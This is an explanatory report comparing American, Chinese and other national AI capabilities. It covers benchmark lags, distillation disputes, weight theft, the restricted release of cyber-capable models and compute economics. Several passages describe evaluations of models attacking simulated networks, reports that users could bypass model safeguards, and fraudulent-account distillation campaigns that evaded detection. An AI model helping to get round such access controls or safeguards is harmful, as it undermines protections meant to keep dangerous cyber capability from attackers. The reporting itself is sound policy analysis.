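The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results overstate what any of the models could do to a well-protected company. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is also uncertain, because it comes from the browser test alone.

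Moonshot's own benchmarks put Kimi K3 much closer to the American models, as DeepSeek's did for V4. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 of Moonshot's benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. A buyer who wanted a general assistant could reasonably consider Kimi K3 equal to the American models. The tests in which Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target are more relevant to a state interested in breaking into computers.

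### How a 3% difference can be half a year

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and called the gap effectively closed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a similar figure from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. On LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of about 3%. The gap had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

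A small percentage gap can amount to a lag of months, because the lag also depends on how fast the leader's score is rising. If the top score on a test climbs by four or five points a year, a gap of 2.3 points is worth about six months. Scores rise slowly when models already solve nearly all of a test. Given the 14-to-1 odds between GPT-5.5 and V4 on CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time on an easy task that V4 solves 95% of the time, and 61% of the time on a hard task that V4 solves 10% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore appears as about five points on the easy task and 51 on the hard one.

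Percentage gaps on an index can mislead even more. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the United States and scored 4.8% below GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI. That percentage depends on the scale Epoch chose, which fixes an older Anthropic model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch had fixed them at 30 and 50, Kimi K2.6 would be 13% below GPT-5.4 Pro.

Whether the gap appears to be shrinking or growing can even depend on the choice of tests. On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported the narrowest gap on record. Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from another index, compiled by Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, which is 28% lower. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests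 it added, including one for made-up answers. The article also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese firms lose access to chips and to distillation. That forecast has no stated method, so it deserves less weight than the measured figures.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators keep describing China as catching up. Both descriptions can be true, because a follower can improve quickly while its lag stays constant. Amodei's argument depends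 on the catch-up time, which none of these measurements estimates.

### France, the Gulf states, South Korea and India

Outside the United States and China, only France has a developer that appears regularly on Epoch's list. The table shows how far behind the American frontier three models from the Paris company Mistral AI were at release. The strict lag is the time since the release of the first American model with a higher score, and the other column uses Epoch's one-point allowance.

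| Model and release | ECI | Strict lag | Lag with one-point allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 127.5 | 3.5 months | 2.4 months |
| Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | 135.3 | 7.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 months | 13 months |

In July 2024 the model from the French company Mistral was ahead of every Chinese model on the list. Alibaba overtook it that September, and by April 2026 Mistral was about nine months behind China as well. The last row may overstate the lag somewhat, because Mistral Medium is not the company's largest line and the list has no score for Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. Even so, although Mistral kept improving throughout, it fell more than a year behind because the leaders improved faster.

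In September 2023, the United Arab Emirates had a model that scored higher than any Chinese model then on Epoch's list. Falcon-180B, from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 111.7. An Alibaba model passed it 18 days later. The institute's most recent model with a score dates from May 2024.

Scores like these are hard to compare without knowing whether a developer trained its model from scratch or adapted somebody else's. In July 2023, two days after Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the British company Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a version of Llama 2 with some further training. It scored three points more than Meta's own model. It also scored five points more than Falcon-180B, but the team in Abu Dhabi had trained Falcon-180B from scratch and could have done so again without Meta. Falcon-180B's score, though lower, is therefore better evidence of which country could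 build such a system alone.

Many national models are adapted from foreign ones. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, which builds on an Alibaba model, and the Indian company Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M, which builds on a Mistral model. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two larger models that it had trained from scratch. South Korea's government required entries in its contest to develop a national model to be original. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose entry used an Alibaba component to process images.

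Epoch's September 2026 list has no scores for models from South Korea, India, Japan or Canada, so these countries' lag cannot be compared directly with China's. A model may lack a score only because too few people have run the usual benchmarks on it. Developers' own results are a poor substitute, as the six-month disagreement over DeepSeek V4 suggests.

Britain's position depends on how one assigns companies to countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. In the data behind the seven-month average, Epoch listed DeepMind's models under both countries, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest score of all. In the May 2026 data, the same models are listed as American only. Britain went from sharing the frontier to having no model near it solely because of this change in classification.

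### Models the public has not seen

All these lags are measured between public releases, but a developer may have a model for some time before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Measured from the announcement, a Chinese model that equalled o3 in November 2025 was more than ten months behind, rather than five to seven, although the released version of o3 was not identical to the announced one. If American laboratories hold back finished models longer than Chinese laboratories do, the published lags are too short.

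Some models are never released to the general public. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model has no score on Epoch's list. When CAISI tested it on the browser benchmark, it scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A comparison of public models alone would have left out the model most capable of attacks.

Military systems are even harder to judge, because armed forces do not publish benchmark scores. A state might have trained a good public model further on classified data, or it might still be using a two-year-old model because approval takes so long. If one state's public models trail another's by seven months, the gap between their military systems could therefore be much larger or smaller, or even reversed.

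## How AI knowledge and models cross borders, and what blocks them

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier partly by reading American papers, hiring people from American laboratories and, by American accounts, training models on the outputs of American systems. States can also download, rent or steal a model. These routes differ in speed and in whether they give a state knowledge of a system, use of it, a copy of it or the ability to build one.

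### Published research

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google published BERT, a language model based on the transformer, in October 2018, and by April 2019 the Chinese company Baidu had a counterpart for Chinese. The US Army researcher Kyle Dotterrer reports in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the number of AI papers posted to the main open archive grew from roughly 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025.

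Engineers in another state can read a paper on the day it appears, and reading it gets them part of the way to building a system. But leading developers now keep their most valuable methods to themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and they need no law or licence to do so. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much useful knowledge still gets out.

Keeping a training method secret can delay competitors by months, as happened with OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and it hid the model's raw intermediate steps from users. DeepSeek demonstrated a reasoning model in November and published R1, with its weights and a description of the method, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek had a head start, since it had published work in February 2024 on teaching models mathematics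 by rewarding correct answers. The release of o1-preview also showed that reasoning models worked, which probably helped DeepSeek decide where to focus its effort.

Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. DeepSeek has described its methods in more detail than its American rivals have, and American engineers can read its papers.

### Researchers who move

Written instructions often leave out what makes a method work. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and every team that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Scholars use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people have but can't fully write down. A state that hires an experienced AI researcher gets some of this knowledge, which brings it closer to being able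 to build an AI system itself.

Several senior people have moved from American to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. The wider flow is harder to measure. Dotterrer cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracked top AI researchers by their papers at a leading conference. The share working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. These figures reveal little about what researchers brought with them, and they leave out anyone whose employer forbids publication.

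MacroPolo found that researchers moved between countries less often over the same period, so much of the Chinese growth must have come from people who trained and stayed in China. DeepSeek's staff fit that pattern. According to an analysis that Dotterrer cites, nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors studied at Chinese universities, and almost half studied nowhere else. DeepSeek could evidently get close to the frontier with few people who had worked in an American laboratory.

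Governments have only weak means of stopping people from changing jobs. California, where most leading American developers have their offices, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. An employer can sue over stolen documents, but a former employee will still remember which experiments failed. China has tried to keep people from leaving the country, and in 2025 the American press reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports.

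### Open-weight models and who uses them

Anyone with a good connection can download and keep a working copy of an open-weight model within hours of its release. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for open models, found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and models from American developers just under 16%. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so download counts overstate the number of users.

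Traffic figures are a better guide to how much models are used. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models handled an average of 13% of OpenRouter's traffic over a year ending in late 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch models, so the share among ordinary companies is probably lower.

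Some of the users are prominent. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme moved its model for South-East Asian languages from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

American open weights have also reached the Chinese armed forces. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model to handle military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not take back the weights. The model was already old and fairly weak, and the report did not show that any Chinese unit used it in the field.

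The only firm barrier is a developer's decision not to publish. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the next administration withdrew it that May before companies had to comply. In a Chatham House paper on how military spending may change the AI race, Katja Bego (2026) suggests that a fall in AI investment could shift attention from expensive frontier systems to cheaper open ones, which would help smaller states compete by using AI.

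### Paid access over the internet

Renting is the quickest way to use a frontier model, because a foreign customer can often start on the day of release. It is also how most people outside the United States and China first get the technology. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of the world's population using large AI models at about one in ten, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Customers can use the model, but they don't receive the model file or the ability to build another.

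AI companies restrict who may buy access to their models. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere with majority Chinese ownership. The directive of June 2026 went much further, barring all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal checks on their users' nationality.

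Such limits work best against large, law-abiding customers, such as a bank in Frankfurt, because they won't lie about who they are. Buyers willing to use a false identity or an intermediary are harder to exclude, and the American accusations about distillation concern such buyers.

### The dispute over distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model, by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, can get much of its skill at a particular kind of task without repeating the research behind it. When DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model by trial and error, the model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 73% when it was trained instead on the outputs of R1, a stronger DeepSeek model. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier would still take stronger base models and more training.

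OpenAI first said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still doing so and was trying to avoid detection. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of violating its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

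In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation and complained of unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. The three companies that Anthropic named did not respond to reporters when the accusation appeared. DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge in September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said that its base model had learned from web pages, many of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

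Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and outsiders can't check how it linked accounts to companies. Even if every figure is right, the three campaigns differ greatly in importance. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that, while MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times as many. Distilling Claude could therefore more plausibly explain some of MiniMax's progress than much of DeepSeek's.

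American developers have responded to distillation by closing suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning. These measures make distillation harder but can't stop it while millions of people can use the same model, because an imitator's requests can look much like those of a busy customer. A model that only a few hundred vetted organisations can use is far harder to distil.

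### Theft of weights and trade secrets

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working copy at once, just as downloading an open-weight model does. By the end of 2025 there was no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the first LLaMA model, and within about a week a copy was circulating freely. Dotterrer recalls that outside programmers produced improved and smaller versions within weeks. In January 2024 someone at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models.

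Stolen documents can help a rival build its own system. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers while setting up a company in China. Ding began copying the files in 2022, and Google did not discover it until late 2023. A government that stole model weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

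In 2024, the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to defeat most operations by the most capable states, and RAND thought developers would need years of work and government help to reach it. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most capable models' weights. Because the weight files are so large, this limit makes them slow to steal. Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop the best-equipped states.

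### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public, because the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations, most of them American companies, could use the model to check their own code, but Anthropic kept the weights. The organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). The US and British governments' testing institutes also examined the model.

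Other governments had to ask for access. On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. Goel's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* cites a list of countries that the Financial Times obtained from unnamed sources: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The United States and Britain bring the total to 16 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America.

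An organisation may have access when its country's government doesn't. The South Korean participants that Goel names are the companies Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Japan had been seeking access, and its government got it about eight weeks after the announcement. The finance minister confirmed the government's access in Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. NATO was on the Financial Times list, and the European Commission confirmed an invitation to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

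Under the terms in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), every new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A private company was thus deciding which foreign institutions got a capability of military value.

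Ten days later the US government took over the decision. Its order covered Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not affect older models, so partners abroad probably kept access to Mythos Preview.

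| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, mostly American companies | Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software |
| 2 June | About 150 more in over 15 countries, including Japan's government | Mythos Preview, after meeting Anthropic's security requirements |
| 12 June | No customers | Washington barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone |
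| 26 June | More than 100 approved American organisations | Mythos 5, with no licence needed for their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | Vetted customers again | Washington lifted the controls on Mythos 5 |
| 30 November | Verified security teams in the US public sector | Mythos 5.2, in a cloud service for American government work |

The government drew up the list of customers for the partial return of 26 June. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) quotes a critic who complained that nobody knew how officials had chosen them. The same day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) attributes the full lifting of the restrictions to Anthropic's promise to look for security risks in the models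 and deal with them.

The government had reportedly acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), officials also feared that a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Neither Anthropic nor the government has publicly shown that the group did. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed in Mythos, so only the safeguards keep foreign users of Fable 5 from using Mythos's abilities.

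Even American agencies did not have steady access to models developed in their own country. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), also reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5 during a dispute over Anthropic's status as a government supplier. The November offer in Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) came almost eight months after private companies had begun to use the first version.

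### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI restricted functions more than whole models. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra first to vetted members of its Daybreak programme, then to a wider public in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

Daybreak has two tiers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) explains that Blue members use OpenAI's general models for defensive work, while Red members can use special models that refuse far fewer requests. Applicants must prove their identity and sign legal statements, and since September individuals have needed a physical security key to log in. Whether OpenAI's models will help with an attack depends almost entirely on the customer's tier. In OpenAI's own test of advanced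 hacking requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model under Blue access 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%.

These rules apply to people and organisations, so a foreign ministry or cybersecurity agency has to apply like anyone else. Japan announced its access to Mythos, but no foreign government has announced access to Astra's unrestricted cyber functions. Since 5 November the strongest version has been a separate model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which OpenAI offers through Daybreak. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that only some Daybreak Red members got it at first, while Daybreak as a whole has thousands of members.

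Staged release can at best gain time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and by September OpenAI was warning about Astra's hacking ability. Chinese developers were further behind. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in the summer, it never managed the most serious kind of browser attack. Defenders can use that time to fix their software, but only as fast as people can work. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, and Anthropic says checking, reporting and fixing them is now the slow part.

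Restricting access also hinders the defenders it excludes. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue holds them back while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection will become stronger as open-weight models improve. For now it applies mainly to ordinary attacks, since open-weight models still can't carry out the hardest ones.

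### Whether ideas can be held back

Dotterrer argues that nobody can hoard the ideas behind AI, and that rivals now copy a breakthrough within months or even weeks. One of his examples is LLaMA, which programmers improved within weeks, but they already had the weights. That case shows how fast people can adapt a finished model and is weak evidence of how fast they could have made one. His example of R1 supports the claim better, because DeepSeek trained it from its own base model.

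Four cases in which OpenAI withheld a model or its methods give a rough range for how long that kept others away.

| Model | First comparable model from outside | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (February 2019) | A copy by two computer science graduates in the United States, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, August 2021 | 15 months |
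| GPT-4 (March 2023) | The first Chinese model to surpass it on Epoch AI's index, May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The cases in the table differ. OpenAI had published GPT-2's design and withheld only the weights, and other American developers matched GPT-4 before any Chinese company did. But in every case a competent outsider matched the original within 15 months, without any known theft of weights. The table includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many groups read the same papers and failed.

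Intelligence agencies have also seen outsiders rediscover their secret mathematics. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which concern the physical world and which a clever enough outsider can work out. Their example is public-key cryptography, a way to send secret messages without first sharing a key. A mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised one such system in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. American researchers independently published essentially the same system four years later. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten the time such secrets last. If it does, a laboratory's training methods are an obvious candidate, although they do not measure the effect.

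Practical know-how spreads more slowly than ideas. When Meta trained a counterpart to GPT-3 in 2021 and 2022, its engineers had OpenAI's description of the design and plenty of chips. They still had to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures, and at other times had to adjust the settings when learning became unstable. Meta published the engineers' logbook, which is one of the few public records of this kind of work. Most developers keep theirs private, so rivals have to make the same mistakes themselves.

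Private data is also hard for outsiders to reproduce. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, but released neither the training data nor the full code. Hugging Face started a project in January 2025 to reconstruct the missing parts. By May its engineers had used R1's outputs as training data to match one of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but they had not rebuilt R1 itself.

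The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Dotterrer's. Keeping a method secret seldom delays a well-funded, experienced rival by much more than a year, and in o1's case the delay was four months. Weaker developers gain far less from published research and models. Engineers in Paris and Abu Dhabi could read the same papers as DeepSeek's engineers and download DeepSeek's models. Yet Mistral went from about three months behind the American frontier in 2024 to more than a year behind in 2026, and Abu Dhabi's Falcon models stopped being competitive. The two developers may have lacked know-how, data or money for chips, but published results can't show how much each mattered.

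## How falling training costs and access to chips set the pace

A developer can read every published paper and still lack the compute to train a competitive model. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. For example, Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

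### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer who spends *i* dollars gets f_h(i) calculations, where f_h depends on the chips on sale that year. The performance *p* of the finished model is then:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

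Here f_a depends on the algorithms known that year. Both functions rise over time, so reaching a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys higher performance each year, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the biggest spender too.

A capability can spread widely while the company that had it first stays ahead. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in software once its performance passes a certain level. The company with the largest budget reaches that level first. A medium-sized company follows when the price of training has fallen far enough, and eventually a student with a few chips does too. By then the first company has used the same fall in costs to train a much better model.

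The leader's advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a small firm with such a program is now about as well off as the richest laboratory. But in a direct contest, a small difference can matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, where a slightly faster program can beat its rivals to a profit. A military program that plans supplies can be good enough whatever the enemy uses, but one that breaks into networks has to beat the current defences.

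### How long a follower waits

Suppose the leader uses an amount of compute C to reach a new ability, and the compute needed for that ability then falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it is C/rᵗ. A follower with 1/k of the leader's compute can afford the training run when C/rᵗ = C/k, so the wait in years is:

t = ln(k) / ln(r)

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (r) | Follower has a tenth of the leader's compute (k = 10) | Follower has a hundredth (k = 100) |
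|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio k. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, which corresponds to an r between about 3 and 10.

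### Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls

Published estimates of r range from less than 2 to about 60. Pilz and colleagues cite two of the lower ones, both from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 97.7% by 2019, which makes r about 1.7. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the data to 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, which makes r about 2.5.

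For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a margin of error from five to 14 months, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). That halving time is equivalent to an r of 2.8. A second paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated an r of roughly 6. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimated an r of 16 or 60 in 2025, depending on how he averaged his results.

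Much of the disagreement is about what to count as progress. The 2024 paper measured how well models predict text after the first stage of training. The two later estimates use benchmark scores, which also rise when developers improve the later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step. Scher tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach a given score. This measure is close to what a follower needs to know, but it includes savings from distillation and from tuning models to the tests.

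Epoch AI lists estimated training compute beside its capability scores, and comparing a few pairs of models shows how unstable such calculations are. In March 2025 DeepSeek's V3, trained with about an eighth of the compute, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nine months earlier. That implies an r of at least 15. In May 2025 a new version of DeepSeek's R1 equalled the three-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again with about an eighth as much compute. This second pair would imply that the requirement falls almost 4,000-fold a year. More likely, Anthropic had used more compute than that score required. Epoch's figures for the two Claude models are also rough estimates, because Anthropic does not publish its training compute.

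### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each budget as fixed, but the leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and training GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. For a follower whose budget stayed the same, k would have risen more than twentyfold in three years. At r = 3, this adds nearly three years to the wait. If the follower's compute also grows by a factor of g each year, the wait becomes ln(k)/(ln(r) + ln(g)). At r = 3, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and triples it every year waits about one year instead of two.

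The rate at which costs fall, r, also differs between developers. Leading developers keep their best algorithms to themselves, so costs may fall more slowly for outsiders. Pilz and colleagues think such improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Some large developers also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than their customers can. However, a follower's costs may fall faster than published research alone would allow if it distils the leader's models.

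A lack of data or skill can delay a follower that has plenty of compute. Few navies, for example, have good recordings of foreign submarines, and a larger computer would not provide them. A state that has just bought its first large cluster may also spend months learning to keep it running, but in the formula that cluster is fully useful from the first day.

### Where the world's AI compute is

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

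The latest national shares come from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, about 10% was in China (including Chinese-made chips), and around 18% was in all other countries. An earlier Epoch AI count, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. But that count covered only the large chip clusters Epoch knew about, so the two figures do not show that China's share fell. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had powerful scientific computers, barely featured.

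*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent computing power from abroad, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it. Ownership is even more concentrated. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute, including compute they had installed in other countries.

With 72% against 10%, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. The waiting-time formula then gives these results:

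| r | Wait with constant compute | Wait if the follower's compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 13 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 9 months | 6 months |

China's measured lag averaged seven months, about a third of what the lowest value of r predicts with constant compute. Several combinations of r and compute growth predict a lag close to seven months, so the measured lag isn't enough to determine which is right. Assuming that China's compute grows at the world rate may also overstate its growth, because American controls limit the chips it can buy.

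National totals may be the wrong figures to compare, since each model comes from one developer. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside frontier labs. If the Chinese government could put most of the country's chips into a single project, that project might have as much compute as OpenAI, but China would have far less left for everything else.

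### Training a model and running it for millions of users

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can train competitive models despite a shortage of chips because it can give enough of them to a few projects. In RAND's view, the shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

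The difference between training and deployment matters most when a job needs many copies of a model. Suppose two states have the same model, with the same benchmark scores, and each copy needs eight chips. State A has 720,000 chips and can run 90,000 copies, while state B has 100,000 chips and can run 12,500. If A's copies can check all the software in a national power grid for flaws in one week, B's need just over seven weeks. An algorithm that halves the chips per copy doubles the number of copies each state can run, so B still takes about seven times as long as A.

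The waiting-time formula doesn't predict when B will catch up in deployment, because cheaper computing helps both states equally. To catch up, B needs either more chips or less work for its models to do. A small country may have enough copies for its small power grid, and a ministry that wants one good translation of a treaty needs only one copy. Pilz and colleagues see the ability to run many copies as an advantage for defenders, because a large company could run more copies than its rivals, or faster ones, to find and fix weaknesses, even when the rivals' models are about as good.

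An open-weight model can run on chips outside the country that trained it. Foreign users such as Cursor and Airbnb can run Chinese models on American chips. China's chip shortage therefore limits the use of Chinese models inside China more than abroad.

### American controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI diffusion rule, which covered both chips and the weights of closed models. The rule set three tiers for chip sales: close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely unable to buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced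 Computing* (2026). The limits never applied to any country, so there is no evidence of how much they would have slowed the middle tier.

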